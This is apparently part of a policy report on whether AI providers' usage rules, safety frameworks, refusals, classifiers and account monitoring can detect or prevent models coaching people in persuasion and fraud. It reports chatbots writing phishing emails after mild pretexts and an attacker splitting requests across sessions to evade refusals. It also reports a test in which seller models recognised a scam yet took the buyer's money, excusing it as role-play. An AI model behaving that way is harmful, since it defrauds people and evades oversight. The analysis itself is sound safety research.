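Anthropic's latest revision makes its rules on propaganda easier to apply to training. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company gathered rules from its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation into a new section on deceptive campaigns, whether political or commercial. Users may not hide who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion. They also may not contribute to "tools, systems, or infrastructure" for deceptive campaigns. Courses on running fake personas and guidebooks like those of the Iranian institutions could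 count as such systems, but Anthropic doesn't mention courses or guidebooks.

Anthropic has loosened its rules on open campaigning. Its 2025 *Usage policy update* replaced a blanket restriction that users said had also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The 2025 rules still prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, points out that this ban is missing from the newer version.

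Anthropic now prohibits mass automated calls and messages to voters only if they hide their artificial origin, and it requires chatbots that talk to the public to disclose that they are AI. A campaign could therefore use Claude for automated outreach that OpenAI would forbid, if the bot identified itself as AI and followed Anthropic's other rules.

| Activity | OpenAI: lawful campaign | Anthropic: lawful campaign | Both: fraud |
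|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | Allowed if a person delivers them | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Role-play practice | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not named, but within the general ban |
| Staff training | Not mentioned, though staff briefings are allowed | Not mentioned | Not named, but within the general ban |
| Automated outreach | Banned | Not banned if its AI origin is disclosed | Banned |

Anthropic's policy is mainly a list of prohibitions, so users can normally assume that it allows lawful activities it doesn't mention. The list also affects what the company counts as misuse. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002%. If that share applies to the whole sample, about five conversations broke the rules. The figure wouldn't include a canvasser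 rehearsing an honest doorstep pitch, so it doesn't measure how much lawful coaching takes place.

Some rules affect practice tools, but they protect the trainee, not the strangers the trainee will later call. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations used in hiring or in evaluating workers, and the worker must know that AI was involved. A fundraising firm that chose canvassers by their practice scores would have to comply. Except for medical or safety reasons, OpenAI prohibits inferring people's emotions at work or in education, which could prevent a voice tool from commenting on a trainee's nerves.

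OpenAI restricts one kind of teaching, the training of rival AI models on its models' output. One reason it gives is that such training "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". Similarly, a scammer coached by a model acquires the skill without the model's refusals. The comparison has limits, since a person has a conscience, can go to prison and can't be copied onto a thousand computers. OpenAI's reasoning still applies in part to people, but the company has no equivalent rule for teaching them.

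### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Usage policies set rules for users, while a safety framework states which dangerous abilities the company itself will test for before releasing a model, and what protection it will require if it finds them. OpenAI's original framework included persuasion among these abilities, but the company removed that category in April 2025.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company fully tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

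1. There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
2. Tests can measure it.
3. The harm could be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. The harm would be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet its criteria, but it cited only its definition of severe harm and didn't discuss the other criteria. It now deals with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its bans on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions across society, and it cites its support for standards and laws on tracing the origin of AI content as an example. Tracing would do little about coaching,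 because a coached person's own words contain no AI content to label.

Coaching would probably fail the criteria more clearly than persuasion by a model does. Organisations were training canvassers and scammers long before 2021, and a skill spreads slowly when each person has to learn it. It would also be hard to attribute hundreds of billions of dollars in damage to practice sessions. But researchers can measure the effects of coaching, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with the debaters.

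The removal of persuasion divided outside experts. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, who called the removal a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology feared that companies would give risks a lower priority just as their systems approached them.

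A safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn don't name, defended the decision, calling usage terms a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion because it is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a chemical attack. Etzioni's concern looks stronger since the 2026 trials, in which AI out-persuaded every group of humans. Those trials also weaken the claim that persuasion is hard to test, although they required thousands of participants.

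In the essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but objects that OpenAI didn't even make it a "research category", the level for risks that need more study before the company can fully track them. Bringing back the old persuasion category wouldn't have covered coaching, though. Its highest threshold, which Mowshowitz quotes, was content persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone" to act on certain beliefs. That threshold concerned how persuasive a model's own words are, and a model could fall far short of it and still be a good teacher.

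### Harmful manipulation in newer frameworks

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It set a warning level for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings as those people interact with the model. The company based the addition on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. The warning level applies to a chatbot that talks to victims, but not to a model that teaches a scammer, because the scammer's victims never interact with the model.

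The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers manipulation. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament complained that the draft made mandatory testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final version, from July 2025, requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation.

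In response to the code and a Californian law, OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses alongside the first. It lists four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its description of manipulation includes using a model's capabilities to conduct influence operations or interfere in elections. That could cover propagandists coached by a model, since the model doesn't have to produce the propaganda itself.

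In practice, manipulation gets much less attention than the other three risks. OpenAI has defined three tiers of capability for each of the others but none for manipulation, and calls its approach there "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm from the other three and is still developing a way to do this for manipulation. It believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This makes sense for a network of fake accounts, which leaves evidence as it operates, but less sense for an operative who has learned from the model and stopped using it.

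The older framework remains in use. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) applies it to a forthcoming model and reports that the company couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability.

### Tests of models and tests of people

Anthropic's published election tests measure what models do. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate. The legitimate ones include requests to create campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations based on the tactics of influence operations, the two models did so 94% and 90% of the time, respectively.

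Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation by themselves. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. The influence operation test measures automation, and the longer conversations test whether a model will help. Neither test has a person learn from the model and then try to persuade someone without its help.

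OpenAI's rules on biology are a better starting point. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI includes "skill-building" in the biological and chemical category and asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021. It can also commission laboratory studies to find out. Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial is broadly this kind of study, though its participants kept access to AI throughout. For persuasion, a company could have novices practise with either a new model or ordinary training materials, then try to persuade strangers without AI a few weeks later. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes such a test.

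Cost and time may be part of the reason. OpenAI wants tests that can keep up with frequent releases, but a study with a delay would take weeks or months and need many recruits. Scaling up from the debaters' trial, which had 43 persuaders, a company would need roughly 200, and proportionally more conversations, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 percentage point. It would need fewer recruits to detect the large gains that would justify new safeguards. It could also run the study after release and repeat it only when a new model seemed to be a much better teacher.

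### The case for human delivery

OpenAI's campaign rule depends heavily on who delivers a message, which protects a lot of ordinary speech. Politicians have long had help with their speeches, and a candidate who can't afford a speechwriter can get some of that help from a model. A rule against rehearsal would also affect union representatives and anyone preparing to speak at a public meeting. A person delivering a message can refuse to repeat a false claim, notice that a listener is upset, and answer for their words later.

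Some people in the campaign business make a similar distinction. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Josh Justice, the head of the texting platform Peerly, accepts AI for guiding volunteers but considers it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. Justice thinks a disclaimer would make this much better but would defeat the purpose of the contact. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win works with progressive groups, worries that people could get a chatbot to say horrific things in a candidate's voice. Peerly has a commercial reason to prefer human texters, but the concern about accountability is still reasonable.

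### The case against it

Using people instead of bots to talk to voters limits scale less than it seems to. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the AI texting firm Vector Political, told NPR that the firm's bots had held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by July 2026. If a volunteer talks to 20 voters in a shift, 500 volunteers could hold 30,000 conversations in three shifts. OpenAI's rules would bar a campaign from running such bots on OpenAI's models, but they would probably let it use the models to train all 500 volunteers.

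Voters wouldn't know that a model had trained the volunteers they met. In North Dakota and California, campaigns must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, but the requirement doesn't cover a volunteer who has practised with one. Requiring volunteers to disclose such coaching would be hard to justify, since nobody expects canvassers to name the handbooks or trainers they learned from.

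A human speaker doesn't guarantee that someone responsible is in control either. Duncan Okindo sent messages to his targets under threat of beatings. The employees of the fake research centre in Latin America apparently believed their work was genuine. In both cases, the people who controlled the deception stayed hidden.

A rule based on deception handles such cases better. Anthropic's ban on hiding sponsorship applies whether a bot or a person delivers the message, so a propagandist can't avoid it by learning the bot's message and delivering it personally. But Anthropic's approach permits openly labelled bots, which could allow the large-scale persuasion of voters that OpenAI wants to slow down. Labels may not reduce the bots' influence much, and a bot can talk with a voter for hours.

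Neither company's rules cover honest persuasion that a model has taught to many people. If coaching adds about 1 percentage point, as it may have done for the debaters, a ban on it would probably hurt unions and small campaigns more than it would protect voters. If a future model could make novices as persuasive as the AI, OpenAI's argument for giving society time to adapt would apply to coaching too. OpenAI's exemption for words "delivered by a person" would then allow much of what the limit on scale was meant to delay.

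## What refusals and monitoring can detect or stop

A usage policy protects people only if the provider can tell when someone is breaking it. Refusals and classifiers work best when a user reveals a harmful purpose, and much worse when the user is practising how to listen, build rapport or handle objections. By monitoring accounts, a provider can infer a purpose from many sessions, but often only after the training is over, and it has to examine lawful users' conversations too. None of these measures removes a skill someone has already learned, so the remaining obstacles are then outside the AI company, such as a bank that blocks a payment.

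### Openly harmful requests

A model can recognize a fake tax demand as a tool for fraud whoever asks for it, but practice at calming a suspicious stranger has both honest and criminal uses. Mai and colleagues found a small difference of this kind even when users stated a criminal purpose. On a six-point scale of usable help, where 1 is a refusal, the models averaged 1.17 for identity theft, 1.46 for romance scams and 1.62 for impersonating a chief executive. All three scores are low, but the models were strictest about identity theft, the most technical of the three crimes. Someone who only wants to rehearse a friendly conversation would probably meet less resistance, though the study didn't test rehearsal.

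Models don't reliably refuse even blatant requests. Reuters (2025) asked six chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people. They mostly refused when the reporters made the fraud explicit, but all six complied after mild persuasion or a simple pretext. Answers to the same request could also vary between sessions. Grok refused one request and then fulfilled it a few minutes later in a new chat.

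Reuters and Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, then sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers. About 12 of them (11%) clicked on a link. With so few volunteers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. The reporters had picked the most convincing emails from several dozen, as a criminal might. The trial shows that chatbots can write phishing emails that work, but it can't measure uplift because it didn't test any emails written by humans.

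Inconsistent refusals are a particular problem with coaching, because a learner keeps whatever a successful session teaches. Suppose a model refuses a request nine times in ten, independently each time. Someone who tries ten times then has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9^10). But the nine or so refusals leave a record, and a provider that counts them across sessions could notice the user.

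Companies can tighten refusals, and Google retrained Gemini after Reuters reported its results. But they have a commercial reason not to tighten them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users.

### A newer test with ten models

A year later, models still differed widely. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play a seller who offers free garden furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire gave the models ordinary instructions, did not try to defeat their safeguards, and had the same model play the buyer. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations.

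| Model (120 conversations each) | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 1 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 |

In the remaining conversations, the buyer left or the two sides reached no agreement. Opus refused or warned less often than Kimi, yet its buyers lost money about a quarter as often as Kimi's, because it usually let them pay on delivery. Squire concludes that refusal rates alone misstate how safe a model is. The same could be true of coaching, since a model might continue a rehearsal but advise the learner to make an honest offer. Refusal counts would miss this advice. But the learner could ignore it, whereas Squire's buyers benefited directly from the model's choice.

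Recognising the scam didn't always stop a model either. In 472 conversations, the model acting as seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and in 133 of those it took the money anyway. Some models reasoned that they meant to deliver the furniture, and others that the exchange was just role-play. Squire points out that they were judging their own honesty instead of the buyer's risk.

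Squire tested automation. A model that decides whether to refuse by judging its own honesty would have even less reason to refuse coaching, because a practice session really is role-play. A model that plays a wary pensioner for a learner deceives nobody, and the person at risk is a stranger the learner will meet later.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI has tried to make its models depend less on guesses about intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a slightly more suspicious question that asked for the same details. The model had learned to judge whether a user's intent was acceptable and then comply or refuse.

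For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", which shift the judgement to the model's own answer. The model can answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest an alternative. During training, each answer earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A clearly dangerous answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. A refusal can still earn something if it explains itself and offers a useful alternative.

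Yuan and colleagues tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones, but the two models differed in many ways besides this training. In a controlled comparison of otherwise similar models, human reviewers rated 90% of answers safe with the new method and 87% with refusal training. They found the answer from the model trained with the new method more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. Unsafe answers from models trained with the new method also tended to be less harmful.

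Answering in general terms and withholding details suits subjects where the details are the dangerous part. A model can explain broadly how car thieves work without describing how to steal a particular car. Advice on conversation seldom separates into safe generalities and dangerous details. "Ask about her garden before you mention money" is specific and useful but contains nothing dangerous, so the model has no safer version to offer.

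OpenAI's new threshold is "meaningful facilitation", which means that an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. OpenAI counts troubleshooting as facilitation, so the rule would cover feedback on a rehearsed scam call. It also tells the model to refuse once a user clearly states an intention to cause harm. Both rules work only if the learner reveals what the call is for.

The reward formula multiplies helpfulness by safety, so it can favour helping even when a session looks doubtful. Suppose, with invented scores, that detailed feedback on a rehearsal has a helpfulness of 0.9 and a polite refusal 0.3. If the session looks innocent, both answers have a safety score of 1, and feedback earns the higher reward, 0.9 against 0.3. If the learner has mentioned a fake trading site, feedback scores 0 for safety and the refusal earns more. In a doubtful case, where feedback scores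 0.5 for safety, it earns 0.45, which is still more than the refusal. That's a sensible result for most people who practise conversations, but it also helps a careful fraudster.

Researchers are still working on making refusals more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. A model that refuses to rehearse a scam might offer to rehearse an honest sales call instead, which would teach many of the same skills.

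### What a classifier can infer

Friendly conversation also gives a separate filter little to detect. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that companies offer to app developers. They used GPT-4.1 to generate 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations that ended before the scammer took any money, and 250 conversations of each of three other kinds. They counted a conversation as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

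| Conversation | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Filters flagged romance-baiting conversations only by mistake, reacting to something other than the scam. OpenAI's filter, for example, mistook an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness for harassment. Such errors add up over a long conversation. If conversations ran for a week at 30 to 50 turns a day, a filter that wrongly flags about one turn in 1,300 would flag 18.8% of them at least once.

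The test may make AI companies' defences look worse than they are. OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly target abusive language, and the companies may use better classifiers on their own chatbots. But the early weeks of a romance scam consist of kindness and interest, without the threats and urgent demands that Llama Guard could recognise in tax scams.

Gressel and colleagues recommend analysing whole conversations for patterns, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. A learner who rehearses only the opening weeks would never produce that pattern. But a coaching session contains more than the rehearsed chat. If the learner asks why a "client" stopped replying when the investment came up, a classifier could use that question as evidence.

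Anthropic reached a similar view of classifiers in the biology section of its September 2026 report. Two researchers had used Claude to study venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design, because it targets known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that no one can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, so a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm. The company now considers programmes for trusted users the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities.

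Intent is probably even harder to identify when people ask for help with social skills. A classifier can look for a toxin's name, but a question about gaining trust contains no such clue. Limiting this help to trusted users would be much harder to justify than limiting help with toxins. Few people need to redesign toxins, and most of them work for an institution that can vouch for them, whereas almost anyone might want to practise asking for a raise. The potential harm from any one user is also far smaller.

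Verification could still work for narrow purposes. A provider might let a verified bank rehearse realistic scam calls with its staff while refusing the same exercise to anonymous users. The bank would face fewer refusals, and other users could still practise ordinary conversations. Verification wouldn't stop a fraud firm that registers as a call centre, and the North Korean job applicants showed that some offenders are good at obtaining other people's documents.

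### Patterns across sessions

Account monitoring can reveal a purpose that is not clear from any single conversation. In the dating-app fraud GTG-15001, the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange showed the deception. In GTG-30006, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but refused less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller sessions. Practicing a skill usually takes many sessions, so a learner may appear harmless in each one without trying to hide anything.

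Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe how Anthropic assesses whole accounts in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They summarised the activity of 832 accounts Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking, matched it to a public catalogue of hacking techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so the result is zero whenever one is missing. Adding them would suit cases where a model coaches a person, since the provider may see a lot of help and no victim.

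Most of these users wanted help with preparation. For example, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had broken into. Monitoring can therefore catch people before they act. However, a hacker's preparation produces malicious code, which is much easier to recognise than a rehearsed conversation. Even so, Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk users often looked ordinary in the kinds and number of techniques they used. Their study also covers only accounts Anthropic had caught, so it can't show how many users the company missed.

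Tips from outside can make up for some of this. A lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate the Cambodian scam network that it exposed in July 2026. A tip about a returning offender led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation. In 2025, OpenAI got a lead when scammers texted one of its investigators.

These leads start with something another person can see, such as a message, a fake profile or a post. A coached scammer's phone call can produce a tip too, but the victim can't know that a model trained the caller or which company's model it was. Companies also see only part of what a user does. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that offenders sometimes use more than one AI model, so someone could learn from one and translate with another.

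### Privacy and false alarms

To detect coaching, a provider has to keep and analyse conversations in which people rehearse very private moments, such as leaving a partner or reporting a manager. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires companies to retain enough data to identify misuse. In one case it describes, a platform serving virologists had used a service with "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't store the content, to hide what its customers were doing. Requiring retention for conversation practice would affect many more people and reduce harm less.

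False alarms are another problem. Suppose a million people practise conversations with a model in a month, and 1,000 of them plan fraud. If a monitoring system flags 90% of the fraudsters and 1% of everyone else, it flags 900 fraudsters and 9,990 other people, so about 92% of its flags are wrong. For half its flags to be right, it would have to flag fewer than one innocent user in 1,000.

Lawful trainers would be among those most likely to trigger these safeguards. A bank that simulates scammers uses much the same language as a scam compound, and a canvassing tool generates hundreds of similar sessions from one account. If the provider bans that account, every volunteer loses access. Potential victims also discuss scams. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them. At the upper end of that estimate, a filter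 that blocked every conversation about scams would block three attempts to identify a scam for each attempt to run one.

Human review would remove many of these mistakes, but reviewers would then read innocent people's rehearsals. Targeted searches also turn up mostly lawful work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

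### A surveillance platform after a ban

Banning a user may not affect a system the user has already built, as a case in Mali shows. A consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to engineer Lakana 360, a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and can produce a file on any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, which disrupted the design work but didn't affect the platform, because it ran on local computers with a local AI model.

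A scammer who has finished practising is in a similar position, but the comparison has limits. Unlike software, which its owner can copy in minutes, a skill can fade, and each new recruit has to learn it. On the other hand, software needs someone to repair and update it, which may be harder for the consultant without Claude, while a person can adapt through experience. Lakana 360 also still depends on an AI model, which a trained operative doesn't need.

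People can also stop for reasons that don't apply to software. The police can arrest a scammer, and a trafficked worker may escape or refuse to continue. Cutting off access to the model doesn't cause these outcomes unless the provider also passes what it knows to someone who can act on it.

A ban may not end the training. After Anthropic banned the operator of the virology platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. OpenAI has found that large scam centres often try to start again after being disrupted. An interruption of a few days is a minor setback for someone halfway through a two-week course.

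### Open-weight models in late 2026

No AI company can monitor someone practising with an open-weight model on their own computer, so the only safeguards are those built into the model.

Developers train some open-weight models to resist fraud. In Squire's test, an open-weight version of Muse stopped selling and warned the buyer in 55 of 120 conversations. But the other open-weight models, Qwen, GLM, Nemotron, DeepSeek and Kimi, mostly ran the scam as instructed. Squire used all six models through hosting firms instead of their makers. These firms could monitor traffic, so using a hosted model is less private than running one at home.

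Learning to talk to people may not require the best available model. Mai and colleagues found that larger or newer models did not consistently give more help with fraud. A small version of Llama 3.1, altered to remove its safeguards, produced the most usable material. Models altered in this way sometimes still added ethical advice. When asked for realistic backstories for dating profiles, one supplied them along with advice to be "authentic and honest". Nobody has tested whether such a model coaches people well, and the trial of novice counsellors found that a poor simulation can teach bad habits.

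Lakana 360 already runs on a local model, and a Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report ran one alongside Claude. Stricter rules at the leading companies could push more users to local models. The rules would still have some value if those models taught less well or took more effort to set up, but investigators would lose those users' logs, which their reports depend on.

### Payments, platforms and warnings

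Controls applied when an offender acts can work regardless of how the offender prepared. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old volunteer in the Reuters test, had earlier given his card details to a real scammer who claimed Gan owed delivery fees. His bank blocked the $200 charge. The same check would have worked whether the scammer had learned from a chatbot, a manual or a colleague. This is one case, and it doesn't show how many payments banks fail to stop.

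Squire's experiment suggests that the terms of payment matter a great deal. Three of the four kinds of simulated buyer paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. The fourth wanted proof of the seller's identity and paid in 21%. The difference was partly due to Squire's instruction that this buyer should not trust strangers. Some sellers still got past the buyer by inventing a name or phone number. A real person could have rung the number to check it, but the simulated buyer could only chat. Payment on delivery would have stopped the scam without the buyer having to judge the seller's honesty.

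Messaging services can remove the accounts and groups that scammers use to reach people. After WhatsApp banned a network's fake investment groups in 2025, the operators told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. The ban evidently caused them some trouble but didn't stop them. Email filters work on a larger scale. BMO, a North American bank, told Reuters that it was blocking 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its staff each month. Neither control can stop someone from talking to a stranger in person.

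Warnings help if people receive them before they pay. OpenAI reports that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month, and that the model correctly recognised examples of every scam in the company's October 2025 report. The company hasn't said how much money this saved. In a romance scam, the warning might come too late, because the early messages look harmless to both people and filters. Gressel and colleagues recommend tests that try to expose a chatbot, but these won't expose a human scammer trained by AI.

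Fraud law applies regardless of how the offender learned to commit fraud. In England, a person commits fraud by false representation if they dishonestly make a statement they know is or might be untrue, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. The law also covers people who possess or supply articles for use in fraud. A saved script might count as such an article, but a skill someone has learned probably wouldn't. Enforcement is weak, however. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting scammers are ever caught.

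Political persuasion has fewer points where anyone could intervene. Courts can punish a coached canvasser for bribery or intimidation under election law, as they could any other canvasser, and platforms can remove a propagandist's fake accounts. But an honest doorstep conversation breaks no rule and involves no payment that a bank could hold.
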